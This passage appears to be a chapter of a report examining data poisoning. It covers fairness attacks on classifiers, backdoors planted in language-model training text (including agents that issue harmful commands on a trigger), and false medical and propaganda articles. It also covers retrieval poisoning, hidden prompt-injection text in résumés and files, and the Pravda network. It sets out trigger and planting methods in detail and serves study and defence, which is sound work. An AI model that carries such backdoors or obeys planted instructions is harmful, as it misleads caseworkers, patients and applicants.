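In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) asked how unfair a model could become through poisoning. In the worst case, the model approves everyone in the advantaged group and rejects everyone else, so the parity difference and the equalised odds difference are both 1.

They proved that an attacker with an unlimited supply of false records can always force naive Bayes to do this. To judge a person, naive Bayes calculates a score for each label and chooses the label with the higher score:

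score(label) = P(label) × P(group | label) × P(feature 1 | label) × P(feature 2 | label) × ...

P(group | label) is the share of training records with that label that belong to the person's group. The attacker adds favourable records for group A and unfavourable records for group B, in numbers that make both labels equally common, and fills in the other features at random. As the attacker adds more records, P(label) and the terms for the other features become the same for both labels, so only the group term affects which label the model chooses.

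Suppose the clean data contain 100 favourable records, 60 of them from group A, and 100 unfavourable records, 40 of them from A. For someone in A, the group term favours a yes by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The next table shows what happens as the attacker adds records.

| False records added | Odds that the group term gives a member of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 (10% of the clean data) | 1.75 to 1 |
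| 200 (as many as the clean data) | 4 to 1 |
| 1,800 (nine times the clean data) | 24 to 1 |

At 24 to 1, a person would get a no only if the rest of their file were very bad, whereas at 1.75 to 1 the rest of the file matters almost as much as before. So the theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a small amount of poison is enough.

Chan and Tong's practical attack needs fewer records because it copies real ones. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the data, including any poison he has already added. He looks for members of group A who get a no from the surrogate and members of group B who get a yes. He copies some of these records, labels the copies from A yes and those from B no, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process until he has reached his quota of poisoned records. At each step, he estimates whether adding records to A or to B would widen the gap between the groups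 more. Unlike the gradient attacks, this also works on models such as decision trees, where a tiny change to a record often has no effect.

They tested it on the German credit, drug-use and COMPAS data, again with gender as the group characteristic. The table shows the change in accuracy and then the change in the equalised odds difference when the attacker added as many records as the clean data contained.

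| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −0.410; +0.453 | −0.405; +0.825 | −0.419; +0.775 |
| Logistic regression | −0.235; +0.828 | −0.244; +0.834 | −0.281; +0.770 |
| Decision tree | −0.215; +0.765 | −0.205; +0.729 | −0.306; +0.775 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.185; +0.324 | −0.249; +0.749 | −0.044; +0.159 |

The equalised odds difference reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve combinations. The anchoring attacks never raised it that high in the same tests, and they often had little effect on decision trees and nearest neighbours, a method that classifies each person by the most similar past cases.

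### Would anyone notice?

The table does not support Chan and Tong's claim that their method is stealthy and maintains overall performance. Accuracy fell by 18.5 to 41.9 percentage points in eleven of the twelve combinations. In the twelfth, nearest neighbours on COMPAS, it fell by only 4.4 points, but the attack also had the least effect on fairness there.

It is hard to make an accurate model discriminate totally without a large loss of accuracy. Given the group sizes that Chan and Tong report, a model that sorted people purely by group would be right about 61 per cent of the time on the German data, 59 per cent on the drug data and 51 per cent on COMPAS. Giving everyone the more common label would be right about 70, 55 and 55 per cent of the time, respectively. In the example with 21 records, total discrimination lowered accuracy by only two points because the original model was barely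 better than chance.

A less ambitious attack is easier to hide. In the same experiment, one version of the anchoring attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression on COMPAS by 0.3 percentage points but raised the equalised odds difference by 0.336. This supports Chan and Tong's broader warning that fairness can deteriorate without a visible loss of accuracy, although their own attack is a poor example. The anchoring attack still required as many false records as genuine ones, and the attacker could generate 100 poisoned datasets and keep the one that reduced accuracy least.

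As with the fax backdoor, the attack is harder to spot if the office takes its test cases from the corrupted archive. If half of those cases are false and labelled by group, a model that sorts purely by group would score about 75 per cent on COMPAS, halfway between 51 per cent on the genuine cases and 100 per cent on the false ones. That is higher than the 66.6 per cent that Chang and colleagues got from an ordinary model on the full data, so the attack could look like an improvement. (An archive that had suddenly doubled in size should still make someone suspicious.)

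False labels can distort the equalised odds difference in the same way. The parity difference is safer because it uses only the model's outputs, as long as the office calculates it on real applicants and knows which group each belongs to. Chan and Tong say that their attack goes unnoticed only if nobody monitors fairness for the group concerned.

There is less evidence about smaller attacks. Chan and Tong report their results for these only in graphs, where their method usually causes more unfairness than the anchoring attacks. But using the surrogate's predictions to choose records, one of their main improvements, helped little when the attacker could add only a few records. Chang and colleagues' 10 per cent attack raised the ordinary model's equalised odds difference on COMPAS only from 0.21 to 0.26, and to 0.28 when the attacker could also change labels. That attack targeted accuracy,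 so a fairness attack of the same size might increase the difference more. These results make it plausible that a small amount of poisoned data could create a serious disparity in an ordinary model, but they don't establish how often it would.

### What a real attacker would need

The attackers in these experiments have a great deal of access. Chang and colleagues' attacker has the clean training data and knows the type of model and the fairness constraint. Chan and Tong's attacker also has the training data, and they leave open what happens if his surrogate model is of a different type from the target. To repeat their main test on the benefits office, he would have to slip 10,000 false cases into an archive of 10,000. An outsider could hardly do this, but a contractor who supplies the whole archive might.

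Several of the attacked models also receive the person's group as an input. Many offices would leave it out, which would defeat the attack in Chan and Tong's theorem because the random features alone give the model nothing to discriminate by. But leaving it out would not stop every attack. If foreign nationals move house more often than other claimants, an insider could relabel honest people who moved as fraudsters, as in the first example with Marta. The model would then flag more foreign nationals even though nationality is not an input. The experiments provide little evidence of how well such indirect attacks work.

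The data are old and small. The German credit set dates from 1994 and provided only 800 training records. COMPAS and the drug survey are standard tests in fairness research, which makes methods easy to compare, but a current welfare or credit system may have far more records and very different inputs. None of the studies tested a system in use or documented a fairness attack outside the laboratory. The closest real incident described earlier is the extremists' manipulation of Google's image search, which insulted a group but involved no decisions about its members.

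The most realistic version of this attack is probably an insider choosing which genuine cases to include in the training data. The insider doesn't need to forge records and can explain the choices as ordinary data cleaning. It is hard to know whether this has ever happened, because the result looks just like accidental bias in the selection of cases.

### When a disparity is unlawful

No measure in this section can by itself establish whether an office has broken the law. Solans and colleagues chose disparate impact partly because some countries have written it into legal texts, but the four-fifths rule works better as a warning sign than as a definition of discrimination. With small numbers, a single decision can change the result. If ten people from each group apply and an office approves eight from A and six from B, the ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. One more approval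 in B would raise it to 0.875, above the threshold.

Lawyers generally distinguish between treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic and applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage. A model that refuses women because "female" is one of its inputs seems to fall into the first category, while one that penalises house moves seems to fall into the second. The office may be able to defend the second model by showing that the rule serves a legitimate purpose and that no less harmful rule would achieve it. The perfect lender described earlier could make a strong case for this defence, even though it fails the four-fifths rule.

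Poisoning weakens that defence, because the disparity no longer reflects any real difference in fraud or repayment. But the office may not know this, and could honestly tell a court that house moves predict fraud in its past cases, when they do so only because someone changed the labels. To answer that argument, a claimant would need access to the original records, or at least to the history of changes to them.

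She would not usually have to show that the office meant to discriminate in the second kind of case, since what matters there is the effect of the rule. That helps her, because the person who intended the harm may be an attacker nobody has identified. (The right to non-discrimination in human rights treaties comes up in a later section.)

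## Planted documents in the training text of language models

The benefits office trained its scoring model on its own cases, but it bought the language model that summarises claim files for the caseworker. That model was trained on far more text than anyone could check. An attacker who wants to influence the summaries, or the answers the same model gives patients elsewhere, can write documents and leave them where the developer will collect training text.

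Language models learn in two main stages. In *pretraining*, a program feeds the model a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. *Fine-tuning* then turns this model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers and harmful requests paired with refusals.

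Outsiders can get documents into pretraining data by the routes described earlier, such as buying lapsed domains and timing Wikipedia edits. Fine-tuning examples more often come from the developer's staff or contractors, so an attacker would usually have to be one of those people or deceive them.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Earlier research measured poisoned text as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data. For a large model, this share is an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew.

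Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of how much text it was trained on. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, but some of the smaller models got half or twice as much, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger word and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

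They measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that a model gives each token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents had no such effect.

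The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The next table compares this total with the older assumption of a 0.1 per cent share.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

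If an attack's success depends only on the number of planted documents, and not on their share of the training data, an attacker needs the same number for the larger model, not 22 times as many. A larger training set also gives the attacker more places to plant them.

The result probably arose because the trigger appeared only in the planted documents. Clean text contained no examples of what normally follows that word, so adding more of it did little to weaken the association. The contractor's fax box worked for the same reason. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution.

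Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. They fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. Other formulas might fit the same data, so the exact numbers are unreliable. In a separate test on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the model switch to German after the trigger in over 80 per cent of cases, whether the total was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

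The amount of clean data can affect an attack even when the number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which models learned to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned to do this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data weakened the effect once each batch (the group of examples used for one update of the model's weights) contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent, even with 400,000 clean examples. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set therefore has reason to plant more than the minimum.

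### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Gibberish is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice. An attacker would have to get the trigger into Marta's file, and the caseworker would then see a nonsensical summary and read the file herself.

It is also uncertain whether such a backdoor would still work in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues planted the switch to German in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and in GPT-3.5-turbo. They then fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples brought it below 30 per cent. This test favours the defender, because the researchers chose examples that targeted the behaviour they had planted. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may have no examples that counteract it.

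A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a harmful command. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5 per cent of test prompts. When the trigger was a word that occurs naturally in some users' file names, the largest model did so on 92.7 per cent of prompts and the smallest on 13.1 per cent.

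So a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, and the attacker need not supply the trigger himself. But these results required poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in Souly and colleagues' main result, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured before any later training, and is not an estimate of how many documents a working attack on a commercial assistant would need.

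Both studies also used models much smaller than today's largest. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size in every version of their attack. Their expectation may be right, but it extrapolates from 4 billion parameters to models orders of magnitude larger.

### False medical articles

An attacker who wants everyone to receive a planted falsehood does not need a trigger. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University tested this using The Pile, a public collection of training text, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

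The researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to TechSpot, and used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles about them. NYU Langone, the hospital where the senior researcher works, described one invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers first replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the text on one of the three fields with such articles and trained models on the altered collection. The models made more false statements about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content on other medical subjects, which is harder to explain.

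The researchers then reduced the poisoned share to 0.001 per cent of all training tokens. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, a test on vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that more than 7 per cent of answers contained errors at this level. The increase is more useful for judging the effect of poisoning, because models also make medical mistakes without it.

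To measure harm, the researchers had clinicians review passages the models wrote. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the review was blinded, so reviewers' expectations about the poisoned models could not influence the ratings. Blinded review by clinicians is a much better test of medical advice than a search for particular false words.

On five standard medical benchmarks, however, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones. One reason may be that a few wrong answers on one topic barely lower the overall score, as with the benefits office's accuracy tests. Choosing among given answers is also a different task from writing advice. Tian and Rizoiu found that some models wrote a planted falsehood even though they gave the true answer a higher probability when the two were compared directly. No model in these runs wrote the true answer while giving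 the falsehood a higher probability, so a test that only compares given answers will tend to make a poisoned model look better than it is.

Neither instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, nor changes to the prompt repaired the models. Checking the models' answers worked better. The researchers compared medical phrases in the answers with a database of established medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, and 81.3 per cent of its warnings were correct.

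Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the planted text has to make up the same share of the training data, 0.001 per cent. If a fixed number of articles were enough, the attacker would need only 2,000. Souly and colleagues' experiments do not show whether a fixed number is enough for false claims about vaccines, because they used a made-up trigger word, which does not have to compete with a great deal of true text as a vaccine claim does.

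### Comments that favour one company

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted preferences between rival companies, including the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A neutral model would do so about half the time.

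The training sets contained about 40 tokens per parameter, so readers can work out the number of poisoned tokens for each model. The table shows the rise in favourable answers over a clean model of the same size, before fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
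| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In each pair, the two models were trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens and the effect was about the same, although the poisoned share of the larger model's training text was a tenth of the smaller model's. This suggests that for some planted opinions, too, the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share. In other comparisons, similar numbers of poisoned tokens had less similar effects. About 600,000 moved a model with 150 million parameters by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by 11.2.

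Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent, the rise in the largest model shrank from 19.0 to 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors, possibly because ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions about companies but contains nothing that would disturb the model's response to an unusual trigger.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how many planted texts would reach the training data if an attacker posted them as comments on other people's websites:

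chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

The first number is the share of web pages with comments, the second is the share of planted comments that remain after a program extracts the page's text, and the third is the share of those that pass the developer's filters. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have comments, to get 250 comments into the training data. Automated programs could do this. But the researchers simulated the process without posting on real sites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam protection.

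Combining this estimate with the 250-document result, as Graf and colleagues do, is also misleading, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of Souly and colleagues' documents. The lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' own largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the same survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to survive, and websites would be more likely to notice.

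The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots" describes an apparent Russian attempt to get false narratives into chatbots through mass-produced web pages.

### A false story about arson

Propaganda usually spreads a story rather than a single fact, and Tian and Rizoiu tested what a model retains of such a story. During Australia's bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts in January 2020 falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists.

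The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. They then asked the resulting models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The false claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers included the false number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

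The passages' wording caused the false claim. It appeared in 58.3 per cent of responses when the passages referred to arrests for arson but gave the correct number, 24, and in none when they gave the wrong number with the correct legal wording.

The posts made up 1.76 per cent of the additional training text, well over a thousand times the lowest share that Alber and colleagues used. The number of false answers varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 out of 12. The experiment shows how a planted story can resurface in a model's answers, but it is poor evidence of how much propaganda on the open web would be needed to have this effect.

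In another experiment, the researchers taught models false capital cities and then corrected them. When the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models again rated the true capital higher in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons. But in a game that used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities, the right city was picked only 10.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4 per cent. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web, the corrected models still scored 82.7 per cent. A developer who trains a model on the truth to correct a known falsehood should therefore test tasks that depend on the fact as well as the fact itself.

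### Health advice and case files

Alber and colleagues' study bears most directly on a person's rights. A parent who asks a poisoned chatbot about a vaccine can get a false answer without typing a trigger phrase, and may act on it without seeing a doctor. Asking the model to explain its answer may not expose the error. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that had learned false facts from continued pretraining gave coherent but false reasons for them, at least in the early stages of poisoning. The errors also carried over to other languages, though more weakly.

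The risk to Marta's file summary is harder to judge. The models in the arson experiment answered from memory, whereas a summarising model is given the file and can copy the correct wording. A planted claim would probably affect the summary most where the file is vague. For instance, the file might say that the office "took action" against a claimant, and the summary might turn this into a fraud finding. The experiment is closer to the case of an asylum official who asks a model for background on an applicant's home region, because the model may then answer from memory. If it had learned from propaganda to describe a persecuted minority as terrorists, its briefing could repeat the claim without naming a source. Both examples are inferences, because none of these experiments used a case file or an asylum claim.

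A backdoor could also single out one person. The models that answered Michael in German show that a name can change how a model responds, and a person's name is in every file about them, so the attacker would not need access to the office. A backdoor that made summaries portray everyone with a certain surname as evasive would do more harm than one that changed the language, and it would be hard to spot from any single file. To plant it the way *Homeopathic Learning* did, the attacker would need to get hundreds of examples into the developer's fine-tuning data, which would take an insider. An outsider would have to plant documents on the web, where the one harmful backdoor that worked reliably after clean training took about half a million documents.

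## Planted documents that language models read while answering

Text planted in training data has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it, and later training may weaken that effect. An attacker gets quicker results from a system that uses *retrieval*, which means fetching documents for a trained model to read before it answers a question. Chatbots that search the web do this, and so would the benefits office's language model if it consulted the office's guidance before answering a caseworker. To corrupt retrieval, an attacker only has to put a document where the system will search.

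### From a question to an answer

Suppose a caseworker asks a language model whether Marta should have declared her travel refunds as income. A program called a retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, much as a face recognition model does with a photograph. It has already done the same for every document in the office's collection. It compares the lists, fetches the documents most similar to the question and adds their text to the language model's input, which also contains the question. The language model then writes an answer from both.

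If the question's list is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the similarities might look like this:

| Document | List | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance: travel refunds are not income | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Guidance on travel to job interviews | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.48 |
| Rules on reporting a house move | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Planted document: travel refunds are income | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |

Suppose the retriever fetches two documents. Normally both give correct guidance, and the model answers correctly. If an attacker plants a false document that replaces one of them, the model reads conflicting guidance. If the attacker also plants a slightly reworded copy, both documents the model reads are false.

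### How many planted documents it takes

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built each planted text from two parts. The first is a copy of the question the attacker expects, which makes the retriever fetch the text. The second is a passage of about 30 words that supports a false answer. GPT-4 wrote these passages, taking one to three tries on average to produce one that misled a model.

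The attacker could not see the document collection, the retriever or the model. The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions per collection, and the retriever fetched the five texts most similar to each question. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| What the planted texts contained | 2.7 million texts | 5.2 million texts | 8.8 million texts |
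|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| The question and the false passage | 97% | 99% | 91% |

GPT-4 did no better, at 97, 93 and 92 per cent for the last row. However, the attacker planted exactly as many texts as the model would read. In the smallest collection, planted texts made up 96 per cent of what the model read, so it usually read nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only if the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those fetched. The models tested are also several generations old.

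Newer studies show more variation. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the share of planted texts that reached the top ten fell from 86.4 per cent in a collection of 100,000 passages to 74.2 per cent in one of 21 million. The share of answers that the attacker controlled fell further, by 18.3 percentage points, possibly because the model also read genuine passages. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) set a stricter standard that also required the planted documents to stay hidden. Only 3 of 50 attacks on a collection of computer-security texts met it. On a general collection, the retriever fetched the planted documents in all 25 attacks, but it also fetched them for harmless questions, which would give the attacker away.

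An attacker can do harm even if the model's answer doesn't rely on the planted text, because planted documents displace useful ones from the search results. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) added five documents per question to two small collections of scientific and medical texts, making up 0.10 to 0.14 per cent of the total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of one retriever's rankings fell from 0.465 to 0.183 in the first collection and from 0.267 to 0.160 in the second. A doctor who relied on such a system could miss a relevant study even if the system's answer contained no false statements.

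### Instructions hidden in documents

The third row of the table shows a different attack, *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker puts instructions in a document or web page so that a model reading it follows them. Zou and colleagues only instructed the model to give a false answer, but an attacker could also instruct a model to leave something out of a summary, rank one candidate first or, if the model can send email, forward a file.

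The attack is possible because a language model has no reliable boundary between commands and data. The office's request for a summary and the text of Marta's file reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. A conventional database can avoid this problem by receiving a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it never runs the name as a command.

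Developers mark where a document begins and ends, and fine-tune the model to ignore instructions in between. This makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions but doesn't rule it out, because the model has learned a tendency from examples, and an attacker can look for wording that the examples didn't cover. The model also can't disregard every request in a document. If a doctor's letter in Marta's file asks the office to phone before visiting, a good summary should mention that.

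### Job applications and other files

The best evidence on how often people plant such documents comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They used a detector to find text that a computer can extract but a person can't see, for example because it is tiny or matches the background, and then used GPT-5 to judge whether the text was an attempt at manipulation. This process flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 per cent.

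This may not be the conservative lower bound that the researchers call it, because they estimate that about 14 per cent of the detector's flags were wrong. They also inspected 100 résumés that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged. They found no hidden text, but up to about 3 per cent of such résumés could still contain it. The true share could therefore be slightly below 1 per cent or several times higher.

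Over 90 per cent of the hidden texts contained no instructions. They were mostly lists of skills or invented experience. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before language models commonly screened applications. Zhang and colleagues' percentages imply that only about 140 of the résumés, or 0.07 per cent, contained instructions for a model. In the collection dating back to 2019, the share of résumés with hidden text rose from between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025.

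The study counted attempts but did not measure whether they got anyone a job. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-promotional text that adds no qualifications improves a candidate's ranking. It did so reliably when the candidates were about equally good and few of them used it. When their quality differed, the text helped less on average but sometimes put a weaker candidate above a stronger one. This harms honest applicants, who drop down the list without knowing why. One attack in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) targets the job instead of the candidate, using hidden text that contradicts or overrides the employer's stated requirements.

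The defence can also harm honest applicants. The researchers checked 100 of the résumés that only the first detector had flagged, and found no attempt at manipulation in 40 of them. Some had decorative text in the background colour, and others contained fragments of a watermark left by a conversion program. An employer who automatically rejected every flagged résumé would reject these applicants because of their template or software.

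In 2025, some scientists used prompt injection to influence the peer review of their papers, according to Zhang and colleagues, who describe the reports of such incidents as largely anecdotal.

Medical and legal files give more people a chance to plant instructions, because many of the documents come from someone other than the person concerned. A hostile landlord could send the benefits office a letter with an invisible instruction for the model to describe Marta as unreliable. The caseworker would have little reason to suspect the letter, since the visible part could be ordinary. In a lawsuit, one side could hide instructions in the thousands of pages it has to hand over, so that the other side's model leaves certain pages out of its summary. These examples are inferences from the recruitment evidence.

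### The Pravda network

The best-known large-scale attempt to plant documents for language models is the Pravda (Russian for "truth") network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) reports that the network has published over 5.8 million articles since 2014, mostly by republishing posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

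Several signs suggest that the articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* reports that the sites were so hard to use that human readers did not seem to be the main audience. The organisation calls the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked plans in which another Russian operation set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems through fake content. This is good evidence that Russian propagandists want to influence chatbots, but they have reasons to exaggerate their success.

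The most often quoted figure for the network's effect comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. The audit covered 15 false narratives, according to UNITED24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia's Propaganda Network "Infects" Leading AI Chatbots*. NewsGuard put each narrative to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to get round safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 48 per cent refuted the claim and 18 per cent did not address it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. When asked why Ukraine's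 president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots answered as if he had, although no such ban existed.

### Grooming or a lack of better sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

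All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to narrow questions, and none were responses to the three questions about false claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a "data void", a topic on which good sources are scarce. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds little besides the propaganda.

Their evidence that ordinary users rarely meet these sites is stronger than their argument against grooming. They reason that if grooming worked, Pravda sites would turn up for all kinds of questions. But the retrieval experiments show that a planted text works best where few correct ones compete with it, so a propagandist who understood retrieval would aim for these gaps. He could also create a gap by inventing an event, because newspapers would not have covered it. A data void explains why a chatbot fetches a false page, but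 someone may still have planted the page for that purpose.

Two tests from 2026 show that how well chatbots handle false claims depends heavily on the topic. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to put 30 questions about false claims from Russia, China and Iran to six popular chatbots. Half the questions were worded as if the claim were true. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, though NPR defined failure differently for search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both.

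GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, such as Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, a French model, did so in 71 per cent. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to Russia or questioned it. About a fifth of Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's presented the claim as true. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times it was asked about Volnoye.

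The results of 5 per cent in 2025 and 70 per cent in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the tests used different questions and counted different things. NewsGuard's audits of false news claims in general are more comparable with one another. The share of answers containing false information rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). One likely reason is that chatbots had previously declined to answer many questions about news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the share at more than 28 per cent for January 2026. None of these three figures measures the effect of the Pravda network alone.

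### Open state media and the language of the question

Chatbots cite sources openly tied to the Russian state far more often than they cite the Pravda network. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Eighteen per cent of the 300 answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Sources attributed to the Russian state appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to questions that demanded material to support a pro-Russian view.

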